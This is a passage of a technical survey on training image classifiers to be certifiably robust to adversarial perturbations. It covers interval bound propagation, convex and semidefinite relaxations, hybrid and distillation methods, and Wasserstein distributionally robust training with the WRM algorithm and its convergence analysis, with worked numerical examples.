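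A network's robustness depends heavily on the search used in training. A CIFAR-10 network trained against the one-step attack, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, correctly classified 87.4% of unaltered images, 90.9% of images under that attack, and 0.0% under PGD. The network had adapted to the narrow set of perturbations that the one-step attack produces. A wider network trained against PGD kept 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack.

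Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD is close to the best possible gradient-based attack. For several test images, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points, and the runs ended at many different local maxima with similar losses. They acknowledged that isolated maxima with a much higher loss could still exist. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes an adversarial example that PGD missed. A small network still labelled a handwritten eight correctly after 200 PGD steps from each of 10 random starts, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. An exhaustive search found a perturbation within the same limit that changed the label to "two".

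The loss at any perturbation found by a search is at most the robust loss. Adversarial training therefore minimises a lower bound on the robust loss, and a lower bound under 0.69 certifies nothing. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) points out that the loss is also misleadingly low for weights where the attack happens to fail, so the optimiser may move towards networks that defeat the attack without being robust. Minimising an upper bound instead tends to steer the optimiser away from weights where the bound is loose, because the loss looks too high there.

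### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest upper bound in common use comes from interval bound propagation, the layer-by-layer method that Huang and colleagues used to find inactive units. At the input, the interval for pixel i runs from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε. It is convenient to write the intervals of a layer as a list of centres μ and a list of radii r. A linear layer with weights W and biases b turns them into

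μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The radius uses absolute values because the adversary can push each input in whichever direction moves the output further. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so applying it to the two ends of an interval gives the new interval.

Consider a unit with weights (1, −1), no bias, input (0.5, 0.2) and ε = 0.1. The new centre is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 and the new radius is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the unit's value lies in [0.1, 0.5]. The input (0.4, 0.3) gives the lower end and (0.6, 0.1) gives the upper end. ReLU leaves this interval unchanged because it contains only positive numbers.

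For one unit in the first layer, the interval is exact. It becomes loose when later layers combine units that depend on the same input. Suppose a second unit has the same weights, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two values as if they varied independently, so it subtracts [0.1, 0.5] from [0.1, 0.5] and returns [−0.4, 0.4]. In a deep network, these errors can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

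The method's advantage is speed, since computing its bounds takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. Gowal and colleagues timed one pass over the MNIST training data for a small network at 1.5 seconds with standard training, 3.5 with interval bounds and 8.5 with seven-step PGD.

### Training on the worst-case scores

At the last layer, the intervals give a lower and an upper bound on every class score. The *worst-case scores* are the lower bound for the true class and the upper bound for every other class. Computing the usual cross-entropy loss on these scores gives an upper bound on the robust loss. Cross-entropy falls as the true class's score rises and grows with every other score, so no allowed perturbation can produce a higher loss.

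For example, suppose the true class's score lies in [2.0, 3.0] and the only rival's in [0.5, 1.5]. The worst-case scores are 2.0 and 1.5, and the loss is log(1 + e⁻⁰·⁵), or about 0.47. This is below 0.69, so the prediction is certified. If no single perturbation produces both scores, the true robust loss is lower.

Gowal and colleagues tighten this bound at the last layer. Because that layer is linear, they can first compute the weights of each score difference and then apply the intervals once. For example, suppose F₁ = h and F₂ = h − 1, with h in [0, 2]. Bounding the scores separately allows F₁ = 0 and F₂ = 1, which suggests that the second class might win. But F₁ − F₂ equals 1 for every h, and bounding the difference directly gives exactly this value.

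Minimising the bound from the start makes training unstable, because the intervals of an untrained network are very wide. Gowal and colleagues therefore minimise

κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (loss at the worst-case scores).

They gradually lower κ from 1 to 1/2 and raise ε from 0 to its target, and they report that the schedule for ε is necessary. They also found that training with a larger ε than the one used in testing can improve results on new images.

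Training changes the network until the bounds become tight. At ε = 0.3 on MNIST, interval bounds alone proved that an adversary could cause errors on at most 8.21% of the test images. An exact solver that needs far more computation, run with a time limit per image, reduced this only to 8.05%. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, where interval bounds gave 55.88% and the solver gave 49.98%. To keep the bounds tight, training must avoid weights for which intervals are loose, even if those weights would give a more accurate and equally robust classifier.

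### Linear relaxations

Tighter methods track how units depend on each other, and differ mainly in how they treat ReLU. If the input z of a unit is known to lie between l and u, the unit is *stable* when l and u have the same sign. It is then always active or always inactive, so it behaves linearly. Only *unstable* units, with l < 0 < u, need an approximation.

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, enclose the graph of each unstable unit in the smallest triangle that contains it. The output a must satisfy

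a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The scores that a network can reach under allowed perturbations form a non-convex set. Replacing each ReLU with a triangle gives a larger, convex set, the outer polytope of the title. Finding the smallest lead F_y − Fⱼ in this polytope is a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. If the smallest lead is positive for every wrong class j, the prediction is certified.

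Solving a linear program for every image and every class would be far too slow, but training does not require the exact solution. Every linear program has a dual, a companion maximisation problem in which any allowed choice of variables gives a lower bound on the original minimum. Wong and Kolter showed that one backward pass through a slightly modified network gives a good choice. The pass starts with coefficients 1 for F_y and −1 for Fⱼ and multiplies by the transposed weights of each layer. At a ReLU, it keeps the coefficient of an always active unit, sets that of an always inactive unit to zero, and multiplies that of an unstable unit by u/(u − l). At the input, this gives a list of coefficients c. The lower bound is c·x plus the contributions of the biases, minus ε‖c‖₁ for the adversary's changes, minus a correction for each unstable unit that counts against the true class. The bounds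 l and u come from running the same procedure layer by layer.

In the x − x example, raising ε to 0.2 puts the input of each of the two units in [−0.1, 0.7], so both are unstable. The true difference between their outputs is still 0, but interval bounds only place it in [−0.7, 0.7]. The backward pass gives a tighter bound. It changes the coefficients 1 and −1 to 0.875 and −0.875, which cancel at the input. Only the correction for one unit remains, 0.875 × 0.1 = 0.0875, so the difference lies in [−0.0875, 0.0875].

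CROWN, which is mathematically identical to DeepPoly, also bounds each unit between two straight lines and substitutes these lines backwards until only the input remains. Its upper line is the top edge of the triangle. Its lower line is 0 if −l is at least u and z otherwise, because that choice leaves the smaller area between the lines. In the example, CROWN gives [−0.1, 0.1], which is slightly looser than Wong and Kolter's bound, but CROWN's bound is usually tighter on ordinary networks. A variant, CROWN-IBP, takes l and u from interval arithmetic and runs the substitution only for the final scores, so its computation grows linearly instead of quadratically with depth.

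### The semidefinite bound

Raghunathan and colleagues took a different route for networks with one hidden layer. In the maximum norm, an adversary can raise the lead f of a wrong class over the true class by at most ε times the largest value of ‖∇f‖₁. Let W be the first-layer weights and v the difference between the two classes' last-layer weights. The slope of every hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, so ‖∇f‖₁ is at most

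the maximum of tᵀ Wᵀ diag(v) s,

where each entry of s lies between 0 and 1 and each entry of t between −1 and 1.

This problem resembles MAXCUT, an NP-hard problem about dividing a graph in two, and Raghunathan and colleagues use MAXCUT's best-known approximation. The objective depends only on products of entries of s and t. After rescaling s to run from −1 to 1, they arrange all such products in a matrix, then maximize over all matrices with no negative eigenvalues and no diagonal entry above 1. This set includes every matrix of actual products, so the maximum over it is a valid upper bound, which a semidefinite program can compute.

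Here too, the dual makes training practical. Any values of the dual variables give a valid bound, and computing that bound requires only the largest eigenvalue of a matrix. Training updates the dual variables along with the weights, so a certificate is available at every step.

Because the slopes can take any values between 0 and 1, the bound on the gradient does not depend on x. It is in effect a bound on the Lipschitz constant of a score difference in the maximum norm, so one computation per pair of classes is enough for every input. However, ignoring x can make the bound loose. In the x − x example with ε = 0.2, the two slopes can differ by 1, so the method cannot give an interval narrower than [−0.4, 0.4]. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (2018), by the same three researchers, introduced a tighter relaxation that applies to ReLU networks of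 any depth. It gave meaningful guarantees for three networks trained without it.

### Why looser bounds often train better networks

Training with a tighter bound often produces worse networks, even though a tighter bound certifies more images on a given network. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same small convolutional network on MNIST with five relaxations and certified each result with the relaxation used in training, at ε = 0.3. They measured each relaxation's tightness as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius on an ordinarily trained network.

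| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| Wong and Kolter's relaxation | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The second method, hBox, treats linear layers and stable units exactly and uses intervals only for unstable units. It is provably tighter than interval bound propagation on every network. If training always found the best weights, hBox would do at least as well as interval training, because it would certify at least as much on the network that interval training produced. Its lower result must come from the optimisation, and Jovanović and colleagues propose two causes.

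CROWN's bound can jump as the weights change. Suppose a network with a single weight w computes max(0, x + w) + 1 for x between −1 and 1. For w between −1 and 1, its smallest output is 1, and interval arithmetic gives exactly this value. CROWN also gives 1 as long as w is at most 0. As soon as w is positive, CROWN switches to its other lower line, and the bound drops to w. At w = 0.01, the bound is 0.01. Lowering w to 0 would raise the bound to 1, but the gradient points towards larger w because it reflects only the slope at the current w. In large networks, such jumps can occur at any unstable unit. hBox also has jumps, at the points where a unit becomes stable.

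The other proposed cause is *sensitivity*, which describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. Jovanović and colleagues shift the first-layer weights by an amount t along the gradient and examine the final bounds as functions of t. Interval bounds are piecewise linear in t. In CROWN and in Wong and Kolter's relaxation, every unstable unit contributes the ratio u/(u − l), whose numerator and denominator both depend on t. These ratios multiply through the layers, so with two hidden layers of 100 units, the bounds are ratios of polynomials whose degree can reach 60,000. Such a function can have many poor local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. However, that degree is a worst case, and a high-degree function need not be rugged in practice.

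Only interval bounds avoid both jumps and high sensitivity, and they gave the best result in five of the six combinations of data and network that Jovanović and colleagues tried. These two properties do not explain how the other methods ranked. CROWN-IBP has both problems, yet it beat Wong and Kolter's relaxation, which has no jumps, in all six combinations. Changing a relaxation to improve one property usually made another worse, and none of the modified relaxations did better than interval bounds.

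Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) tested the explanation more directly in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* by changing the optimisation but not the relaxation. They replaced the loss at the current weights θ with its average over small Gaussian perturbations of those weights. Averaging removes jumps in the loss and makes sharp local minima shallower. They estimated the gradient of this average by comparing the loss at pairs of randomly shifted weights, θ + e and θ − e, and moved the weights away from the shifts that raised the loss.

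On a small MNIST network at ε = 0.1, ordinary gradient training gave a certified accuracy of 91.2% with interval bounds and 90.0% with CROWN. With smoothing, interval bounds fell to 87.0% and CROWN rose to 91.5%. A complete verifier computed all four figures, so the reversal does not depend on which relaxation checks the result. Only the smoothed runs started from an adversarially trained network, which may account for part of CROWN's gain. On CIFAR-10 at the larger radius of 8/255, smoothing lowered certified accuracy with all three relaxations tested, and ordinary interval training remained ahead.

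A faster version of the method averages the gradients at two noisy copies of the weights. Its theoretical basis is weaker because averaging gradients misses the contribution of jumps. For instance, a step function has zero slope on both sides of its step, so averaging its gradients gives zero even though the smoothed function rises. The faster version still improved CROWN training on somewhat larger networks, from 53.2% to 54.9% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

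In that last comparison, CROWN had beaten plain interval training, at 45.4%, even without smoothing. Gowal and colleagues likewise found Wong and Kolter's approach better than theirs on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and worse in every other setting they compared. Loose bounds therefore do not always have an advantage. Their advantage seems strongest at large radii, where training has to restrict the network heavily in any case. Balauca and colleagues leave open whether discontinuity, lack of smoothness and sensitivity are the only causes.

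### Mixing attacks with interval bounds

Interval training restricts a network more than robustness requires, while adversarial training leaves it too hard to certify. The robust loss lies between the quantities that the two methods minimise:

loss at the attacked input ≤ robust loss ≤ loss at the worst-case scores.

The leading methods of recent years fall between adversarial training and propagating intervals from the full box around x. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) describes two of them. One, SABR, first runs PGD to find a damaging perturbation, then propagates intervals from a small box around it. The parameter τ sets the relative size of the small box. As τ approaches 0, SABR becomes adversarial training, and at τ = 1 it propagates a box of the full size. The small box produces much narrower intervals than the full box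 and covers a region where the loss is known to be high.

MTL-IBP combines the two losses directly:

α · (loss at the worst-case scores) + (1 − α) · (loss at the attacked input).

A related method, CC-IBP, averages the score differences before computing the loss. Suppose there are two classes, the true class leads by 1.5 at the attacked input, and interval bounds guarantee only a lead of −1. With α = 0.5, MTL-IBP averages losses of 0.20 and 1.31 to get 0.76. CC-IBP averages the leads to get 0.25, which gives a loss of 0.58. For the same α, the CC-IBP loss never exceeds the MTL-IBP loss, because cross-entropy is a convex function of the scores.

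*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) calls a loss *expressive* if it moves continuously from the attack loss to the interval loss as α goes from 0 to 1. Such a loss may lie above or below the robust loss, so a low value during training does not certify robustness. Training does not need that guarantee, because the certificate comes afterwards from a complete verifier. The verifier splits the problem into cases according to whether unstable units are active and computes a bound for each case, which is slower than computing the interval loss but gives a stronger proof.

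The parameters τ and α also control the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and certifiability, so comparing methods at a single setting is unreliable. Kaulen and colleagues tuned the methods across the whole range and found that SABR generally does better where ordinary accuracy is high and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy matters more.

### Learning from robust teachers

Adversarially trained networks still classify ordinary images better than certifiable ones. Two methods from 2026 try to transfer some of this ability to certifiable networks by distillation, in which one network (the student) learns to imitate another (the teacher). In both methods, the teacher is adversarially trained and has the same architecture as the student.

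De Palma trains the student to imitate the teacher's features, the values that enter the last linear layer. Ideally, training would minimize the largest squared distance between the student's features and the teacher's over all allowed perturbations. This distance is as hard to compute as the robust loss, so De Palma bounds it in the same two ways. An attack on the student gives a lower bound, and interval bounds on the student's features give an upper bound. For example, if a feature lies in [0.2, 1.0] and the teacher's value is 0.5, the squared difference is at most 0.25. The method, CC-Dist, mixes the attacked features with their interval bounds using the same α as CC-IBP and adds the resulting distance to the CC-IBP loss. The students had much higher certified robustness than their teachers, but De Palma found that the method worked only when the teacher was robust.

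Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, use the teacher only on the attack side. Their method, AD-CERT, minimises

(1 − α) · KL(teacher at x ‖ student at the attacked input) + α · (loss at the worst-case scores),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's class probabilities are from the teacher's. The first term has the same gradients as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the true label. If the teacher gives a blurred 4 a 70% chance of being a 4 and a 30% chance of being a 9, the student learns to give similar probabilities for the attacked image, instead of complete certainty. This term is no longer a lower bound on the robust loss, because it does not use the true label.

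In a common experimental setup, Melis and colleagues found that students trained to imitate the teacher's class probabilities had up to 5.4 percentage points higher certified accuracy than students trained to imitate its features. Neither method requires a guarantee about the teacher, because the verifier checks only the finished student. A flawed teacher can make the student less accurate or harder to certify, but it cannot make the student's certificates false.

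## The worst-case loss over nearby distributions and its training by gradient descent

The robust loss is too hard to compute exactly, so the training methods described so far use bounds on it. At ICLR 2018, Sinha and colleagues instead proposed an adversary that can move each input any distance but incurs a penalty for every move. If the original loss is smooth and the penalty is large enough, stochastic gradient descent on the resulting loss provably converges.

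The approach belongs to distributionally robust optimization, a field that Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace to statistics, operations research and control theory. We rarely know the true probability distribution of the data, so we consider all the distributions that seem plausible and choose the decision that does best under the worst of them. For a classifier, we choose the weights θ, and the plausible distributions are those close to the one that produced the training data.

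### Moving probability at a cost

Whether two distributions are close depends on the cost c(x, x₀) of moving one unit of probability from x₀ to x. This cost is half the squared Euclidean distance, ½‖x − x₀‖₂², unless stated otherwise. Changing a label has infinite cost, so the adversary can alter a picture but not its true class. The cost can also be infinite for changes outside a small region of the picture, which models an adversary who can only put a sticker in that region.

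A plan for turning one distribution into another specifies how much probability moves from each point to each destination. The *Wasserstein distance* W(P, P₀) is the lowest average cost of any plan that turns P₀ into P. Suppose the cost of moving a unit of probability a distance d is d²/2, P₀ has half its probability at 0 and half at 1, and P has half at 0.2 and half at 1. The lowest-cost plan moves the half at 0 to 0.2 and leaves the half at 1 in place, for an average cost of ½ × 0.02 = 0.01. Moving the half at 0 to 1 and the half at 1 to 0.2 also produces P, but the average cost is 0.41.

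The *Wasserstein ball* of radius ρ around P₀ contains every distribution P with W(P, P₀) ≤ ρ. Robust training then becomes

min over θ of [ max over P with W(P, P₀) ≤ ρ of E_P[L(θ, x, y)] ],

where L(θ, x, y) is the loss, as before, and E_P is the average under P. Other common measures of distance between distributions, such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, work well when the set of possible inputs is fixed, since they compare how much probability each input receives. A Wasserstein ball also contains distributions over pictures that never occur in the original data, and adversarial perturbations are pictures of this kind.

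### A budget per input and a budget on average

The robust loss of the previous section gives the adversary a separate budget for each input, whereas the Wasserstein adversary has a single budget for the whole distribution and can divide it unevenly among inputs. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, treat both as members of one family. Limiting the longest distance moved in the transport plan gives the per-input adversary, and limiting the average squared distance gives the Wasserstein adversary.

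Suppose two equally likely images, A and B, are at distances 0.25 and 1 from the decision boundary. A per-input limit of 0.2 corresponds to a transport cost of at most 0.02 per image, and the adversary can't change either prediction. If 0.02 is instead a budget for the average cost, the adversary can move A to the boundary. This move has a cost of 0.031, but A has only half the probability, so it uses 0.016 of the budget. The adversary can use the rest to move a small part of B's probability, a little under 1% of the total, across the boundary.

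Such splitting lets an adversary with any positive average budget cause some errors, as long as the boundary is at a finite distance. A guarantee against this adversary therefore bounds the average loss but does not by itself give a certified radius for A or B.

With the same budget ρ, the Wasserstein adversary is at least as strong as the per-input one, because it can use up to ρ on every input. Sinha and colleagues use this to show that an upper bound on the worst average loss in the ball is also an upper bound on the average robust loss when each input has its own budget of ρ.

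The difference also affects how one should attack a network. An adversary with an average budget gains nothing by perturbing an image that the network already misclassifies. Bai and colleagues therefore exclude such images from the attack loss, which leaves the budget for the others.

### From a budget to a price

Searching over all distributions in a Wasserstein ball looks hopeless, since a distribution over images has infinitely many degrees of freedom. A duality theorem reduces the search to a single number γ, the price per unit of cost. Define the *penalised robust loss* at an example (x₀, y₀) as

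φ_γ(θ, x₀, y₀) = max over x of [ L(θ, x, y₀) − γ c(x, x₀) ].

For every ρ > 0, the theorem states that

max over P with W(P, P₀) ≤ ρ of E_P[L] = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E_{P₀}[φ_γ] }.

On the left, the adversary has a fixed budget, while on the right it has no budget but incurs a penalty of γ for each unit of transport cost. The worst average loss under the budget equals the smallest value, over all γ ≥ 0, of γ times the budget plus the average penalised robust loss.

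One direction is easy to prove. Any P in the ball is at distance at most ρ from the center, so subtracting a penalty of γ times that distance lowers its average loss by at most γρ. The penalized loss is at most the average of φ_γ, which is the most an adversary can achieve under this penalty. So for every γ, γρ plus the average of φ_γ is an upper bound on the worst average loss.

To prove the other direction, we must show that some Lagrange multiplier makes the bound exact. *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) gives a short proof. Let V(ρ) be the worst average loss over distributions with transport cost at most ρ. V never decreases, because raising ρ keeps every distribution that was already allowed. V is also concave. If one distribution has transport cost 0.01 and another 0.03, an equal mixture of the two has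 transport cost at most 0.02 and an average loss halfway between theirs.

V is concave, so its graph lies on or below every tangent line and touches one at each ρ > 0. A tangent line with slope γ meets the vertical axis at the largest value of V(ρ) − γρ, which is the most an adversary can gain if it has no budget limit but is penalized γ for each unit of ρ it uses. Hence V(ρ) is the minimum over γ of γρ plus this intercept. Without a shared budget, each piece of probability can move independently to wherever its loss minus its penalty is largest, so the intercept is the average of φ_γ.

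The formula can fail at ρ = 0 if the loss jumps. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, all the probability is at 0, the loss is 0 there and 1 everywhere else, and the cost is distance. With no budget the worst-case average loss is 0, but any positive budget raises it to 1.

A linear loss makes the theorem easy to check. Suppose that shifting any input by u raises its loss by u. Then φ_γ exceeds the ordinary loss by the maximum of u − γu²/2, which is 1/(2γ). For ρ = 0.02, the sum 0.02γ + 1/(2γ) is smallest at γ = 5, where it equals 0.2. Solving the original problem directly gives the same answer, because the constraint allows every input to shift by 0.2. Setting γ = 10 gives 0.25, a valid but looser bound.

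General versions of this theorem date from 2016, when Gao and Kleywegt, in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016), among others, proved it for a wide class of losses. Sinha and colleagues state it for continuous losses and costs. Their own contribution begins with a concession. They no longer ask for a prescribed amount of robustness ρ. Instead they fix γ and minimise

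F(θ) = E_{P₀}[φ_γ(θ, x₀, y₀)].

For a fixed γ, the adversary maximizes the loss minus γ times the transport cost, and the trainer can compute the average transport cost afterwards. The chosen γ is optimal for a budget equal to that average. But as Bai and colleagues point out, it is not guaranteed to be close to optimal for a budget chosen in advance.

### Why a high price makes the search easy

Computing φ_γ still requires maximizing over all x. A neural network's loss can have many local maxima, and gradient ascent may stop at one that isn't the highest. Subtracting a steep enough penalty removes this problem if the loss is smooth.

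Suppose the loss rises by u + u²/2 when an adversary shifts a single input value by u. Its slope is 1 + u, so its gradient-Lipschitz constant is β = 1. The transport cost of the shift is u²/2.

| Price γ | Rise in loss minus price | Worst shift | Rise in penalised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | u − u² | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | u − u²/2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.1 | u − 0.05u² | 10 | 5 |
| 1 | u | none | unlimited |

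At γ = 3, the worst shift raises the loss by 0.625 and incurs a penalty of 0.375, which leaves a net gain of 0.25. For any γ above 1, the net gain has a single peak as the shift varies. At γ = 1, the penalty cancels the upward curvature of the loss, and the adversary gains more the further it shifts.

The same comparison works in any number of dimensions. Let β be the gradient-Lipschitz constant of the loss as a function of the input. In every direction, the loss then curves upwards by at most β. The penalty γc curves upwards by γ, so subtracting it leaves a curvature of at most β − γ, which is negative when γ > β. Written out for h(x) = L(θ, x, y₀) − γc(x, x₀), this means that

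h(x′) ≤ h(x) + ∇h(x)·(x′ − x) − ½(γ − β)‖x′ − x‖₂² for all x and x′.

A function with this property is *strongly concave*. Where the gradient is zero, the middle term vanishes, and the function is strictly lower at every other point. The function therefore has only one peak, which is its global maximum.

In their experiments, Sinha and colleagues use the squared distance as the cost, rather than half of it. This doubles the curvature, so the condition becomes 2γ > β. Setting γ = 1.5 with the cost u² gives the same problem as setting γ = 3 with u²/2.

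Strong concavity also makes the search fast when γ is well above β. Gradient ascent with step size 1/(γ + β) multiplies the remaining distance to the peak by at most 2β/(γ + β) at every step. In the example with γ = 3, this factor is ½. The first three shifts are 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375, and after 15 steps the distance to 0.5 is below 0.00002. With γ = 1.1, just above β, the condition still holds but the search is slow. The factor is about 0.95, and after 15 steps the shift has reached only about 5.2 of the required 10.

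The same calculation explains why this approach suits only small perturbations. At x₀ the cost has zero slope, so the slope of h there is just the slope of the loss. Strong concavity brings it down by at least γ − β per unit of distance. The worst point therefore lies no further from x₀ than

‖∇ₓL(θ, x₀, y₀)‖₂ / (γ − β).

If the loss has slope 1 at an image and β is 100, a penalty weight of 200 keeps the adversary within 0.01 of that image. The method is therefore more useful when β is small. Since β is unknown for a real network, we need an upper bound on it, and a loose bound requires an even larger penalty weight.

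### The training algorithm

Sinha and colleagues call their method WRM. (A review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), remarks that it is not entirely clear what the letters stand for.) Each training step has three parts:

1. Draw a training example (x₀, y₀) and set x = x₀.
2. Repeat x ← x + η[∇ₓL(θ, x, y₀) − γ(x − x₀)] a fixed number of times, and call the result x̂.
3. Update the weights by θ ← θ − α∇_θL(θ, x̂, y₀), with x̂ held fixed.

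Here η and α are the step sizes for the input and the weights. The gradient in the second line pushes the input towards a higher loss, while the term γ(x − x₀) pulls it back towards x₀, more strongly the farther away it is. The search settles where the two terms balance. If the weights must stay within a certain set, the third line also moves them back to the nearest allowed point.

PGD training differs mainly in the second line. Instead of a penalty on distance, it uses a ball of fixed radius and brings the input back whenever it leaves. Under WRM, an image moves further when the loss around it is steeper, and hardly moves when the loss is nearly flat.

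With 15 inner steps, WRM needs 16 gradient computations per example, while ordinary training needs one. Sinha and colleagues report that a simple implementation took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other forms of adversarial training. Their statement that moderate robustness comes at "essentially no computational or statistical cost" therefore applies to the number of training steps and examples needed, not to the time each step takes.

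### The penalised loss is smooth in the weights

Gradient descent on F works well only if the gradient of F doesn't jump when the weights change a little. The gradient of a worst-case loss often does jump, as at θ = 0 in the earlier example θδ.

When γ > β, such jumps cannot happen. The worst point x\* is unique, so Danskin's theorem applies and the gradient of φ_γ is ∇_θL(θ, x\*, y₀). Sinha and colleagues also prove that x\* moves gradually. Let β_θx bound how fast the input gradient changes with the weights and how fast the weight gradient changes with the input. Then

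‖x\*(θ₁) − x\*(θ₂)‖ ≤ β_θx ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ / (γ − β).

Changing the weights from θ₁ to θ₂ changes the slope at the old peak by at most β_θx‖θ₁ − θ₂‖. The slope falls by at least γ − β per unit of distance, so the new peak is at most β_θx‖θ₁ − θ₂‖/(γ − β) away from the old one.

The gradient of φ_γ now changes for two reasons. The weights themselves have changed, which contributes at most β_θθ per unit, where β_θθ is the gradient-Lipschitz constant of the loss in the weights. The worst point has also moved, which contributes at most β_θx times the bound above. The gradient-Lipschitz constant of φ_γ in the weights is therefore at most

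β_φ = β_θθ + β_θx² / (γ − β).

In the quadratic example, let the rise in loss be θu + u²/2, which is the earlier function when θ = 1. With γ = 3, the worst shift is u = θ/2 and the penalised loss rises by θ²/4. The slope of this rise with respect to θ is θ/2, which changes by ½ per unit of θ. The formula also gives ½, since β_θθ = 0, β_θx = 1 and γ − β = 2. At γ = 1.01 the constant would be 100, so gradient descent would need much smaller steps.

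### How fast training converges

A network's loss is not convex in its weights, so no general theorem can promise that gradient descent finds the best weights. The usual guarantee is that it reaches a nearly *stationary* point, where the gradient is close to zero. Sinha and colleagues prove this for F. Suppose that each inner search ends within ε of the maximum of h, that the gradient from a single example has variance at most σ², and that F starts at most Δ above its lowest value. With a suitable constant step size and large enough T, the average of E‖∇F(θ)‖₂² over T training steps is at most

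4σ √(β_φ Δ / T) + 4β_θx² ε / (γ − β).

These constants come from the 2020 revision of the paper; the original version printed smaller ones.

The first term shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, as it does for ordinary training on a smooth loss. With σ = 1, β_φ = 0.5 and Δ = 2, it is 0.04 after 10,000 steps and 0.004 after a million. The second term comes from stopping the inner searches early, so taking more inner steps reduces it but further training does not. Because the inner search converges at a geometric rate, a few extra steps reduce this term substantially unless γ is close to β.

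The proof follows a standard pattern. Because F is smooth, a weight update of size α along a direction g changes F by at most −α∇F·g + ½β_φα²‖g‖₂². The direction that WRM uses is the true gradient ∇F plus two errors. One is the noise from using a single random example, which averages out to zero. The other arises because x̂ is not exactly x\*. By strong concavity, a point within ε of the maximum value lies within √(2ε/(γ − β)) of x\*, so the squared size of this second error is at most

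e = 2β_θx² ε / (γ − β).

Putting these together, the expected value of F after an update is at most

F − ½α‖∇F‖₂² + αe + β_φα²σ².

Large gradients therefore reduce F quickly, but F can fall by no more than Δ in total. Adding up T updates and dividing by ½αT bounds the average squared gradient by 2Δ/(αT) + 2e + 2β_φασ². As α increases, the first term shrinks and the last term grows. Choosing α = √(Δ/(β_φσ²T)) makes them equal and gives the theorem.

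If the loss is convex in the weights, the method converges to the best weights, also at a rate proportional to 1/√T. This condition holds for some linear models but not for ordinary deep networks.

### Where the guarantee lapses

The theorem requires a smooth loss, which ReLU networks do not have. For example, two ReLU units can compute the loss |u| as max(0, u) + max(0, −u). The penalised version, |u| − γu²/2, has peaks at 1/γ and −1/γ with a dip between them. Increasing γ brings the peaks closer together but never merges them. In a large network, the peaks that such kinks create can differ in height, and gradient ascent may converge to a lower one.

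The NP-hardness result that Sinha and colleagues cite against ReLU networks concerns perturbations within a box around the input, and their proof does not extend it to the penalised problem. The convergence theorem still does not apply to ReLU networks, because their kinks violate its smoothness assumption. One can run WRM on a ReLU network, as they do in one experiment, but without any guarantee.

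The theorem assumes that β and the other constants hold for all weights, and that the weights may take any value. Even a linear classifier cannot satisfy both conditions. With one input x and one weight θ, the cross-entropy loss log(1 + e^(−θx)) has a curvature in x of up to θ²/4, which grows without limit as θ grows. A penalty that exceeds β at the start of training may therefore be too small later on. The theorem applies to a network only if its weights stay bounded, and the published proof does not cover the projection step that would bound them.

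In practice, the main difficulty is that a penalty γ large enough for the guarantee may allow hardly any perturbation. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that on MNIST they chose γ in an "unprincipled manner", without making sure that the inner problem was concave. They set γ to 0.04 times the average Euclidean length of an image, or about 0.37. For the trained network, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. When they halved γ to allow larger perturbations, strong concavity failed for more than 10%.

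They suggest checking the condition by computing the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at each training image. This check is only approximate, because the curvature may differ at other points the ascent passes through. A low enough upper bound on β over all inputs would prove that the condition holds, but for large networks such bounds can be far too high to be useful.

When the inner problem is not concave, the search may stop at a local maximum, and WRM becomes a heuristic like PGD training. *MixTrain* (2018), which proposes a different verifiable training method, argues that the WRM bound is useful only for very small regions, for instance up to a Euclidean size of 0.1, and that WRM is also limited because it excludes ReLU networks.

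The theorem also fails when the cost is based on the maximum norm, which most of the literature uses. Suppose an adversary has already changed one pixel by 0.1. Changing a second pixel by up to 0.1 does not change the maximum norm, so the penalty adds no curvature in that direction and cannot cancel the curvature of the loss. Plain gradient ascent also works poorly with this cost, because the penalty has a nonzero slope only for the pixels with the largest change.

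Sinha and colleagues propose a different inner search for this case, a proximal algorithm. Each round takes a gradient step on the loss alone, then reduces every change above a cap to that cap. The cap is set so that the total amount cut off equals the cap times a constant, which is twice the step size times the penalty weight. If this constant is 1 and the changes are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the cap is 0.8/3, or about 0.27, so the first two changes shrink to 0.27 and the third stays at 0.1. Sorting the changes by size is enough to find the cap, so each round is fast. The procedure has no convergence guarantee for the training as a whole.

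### Later methods that need less smoothness

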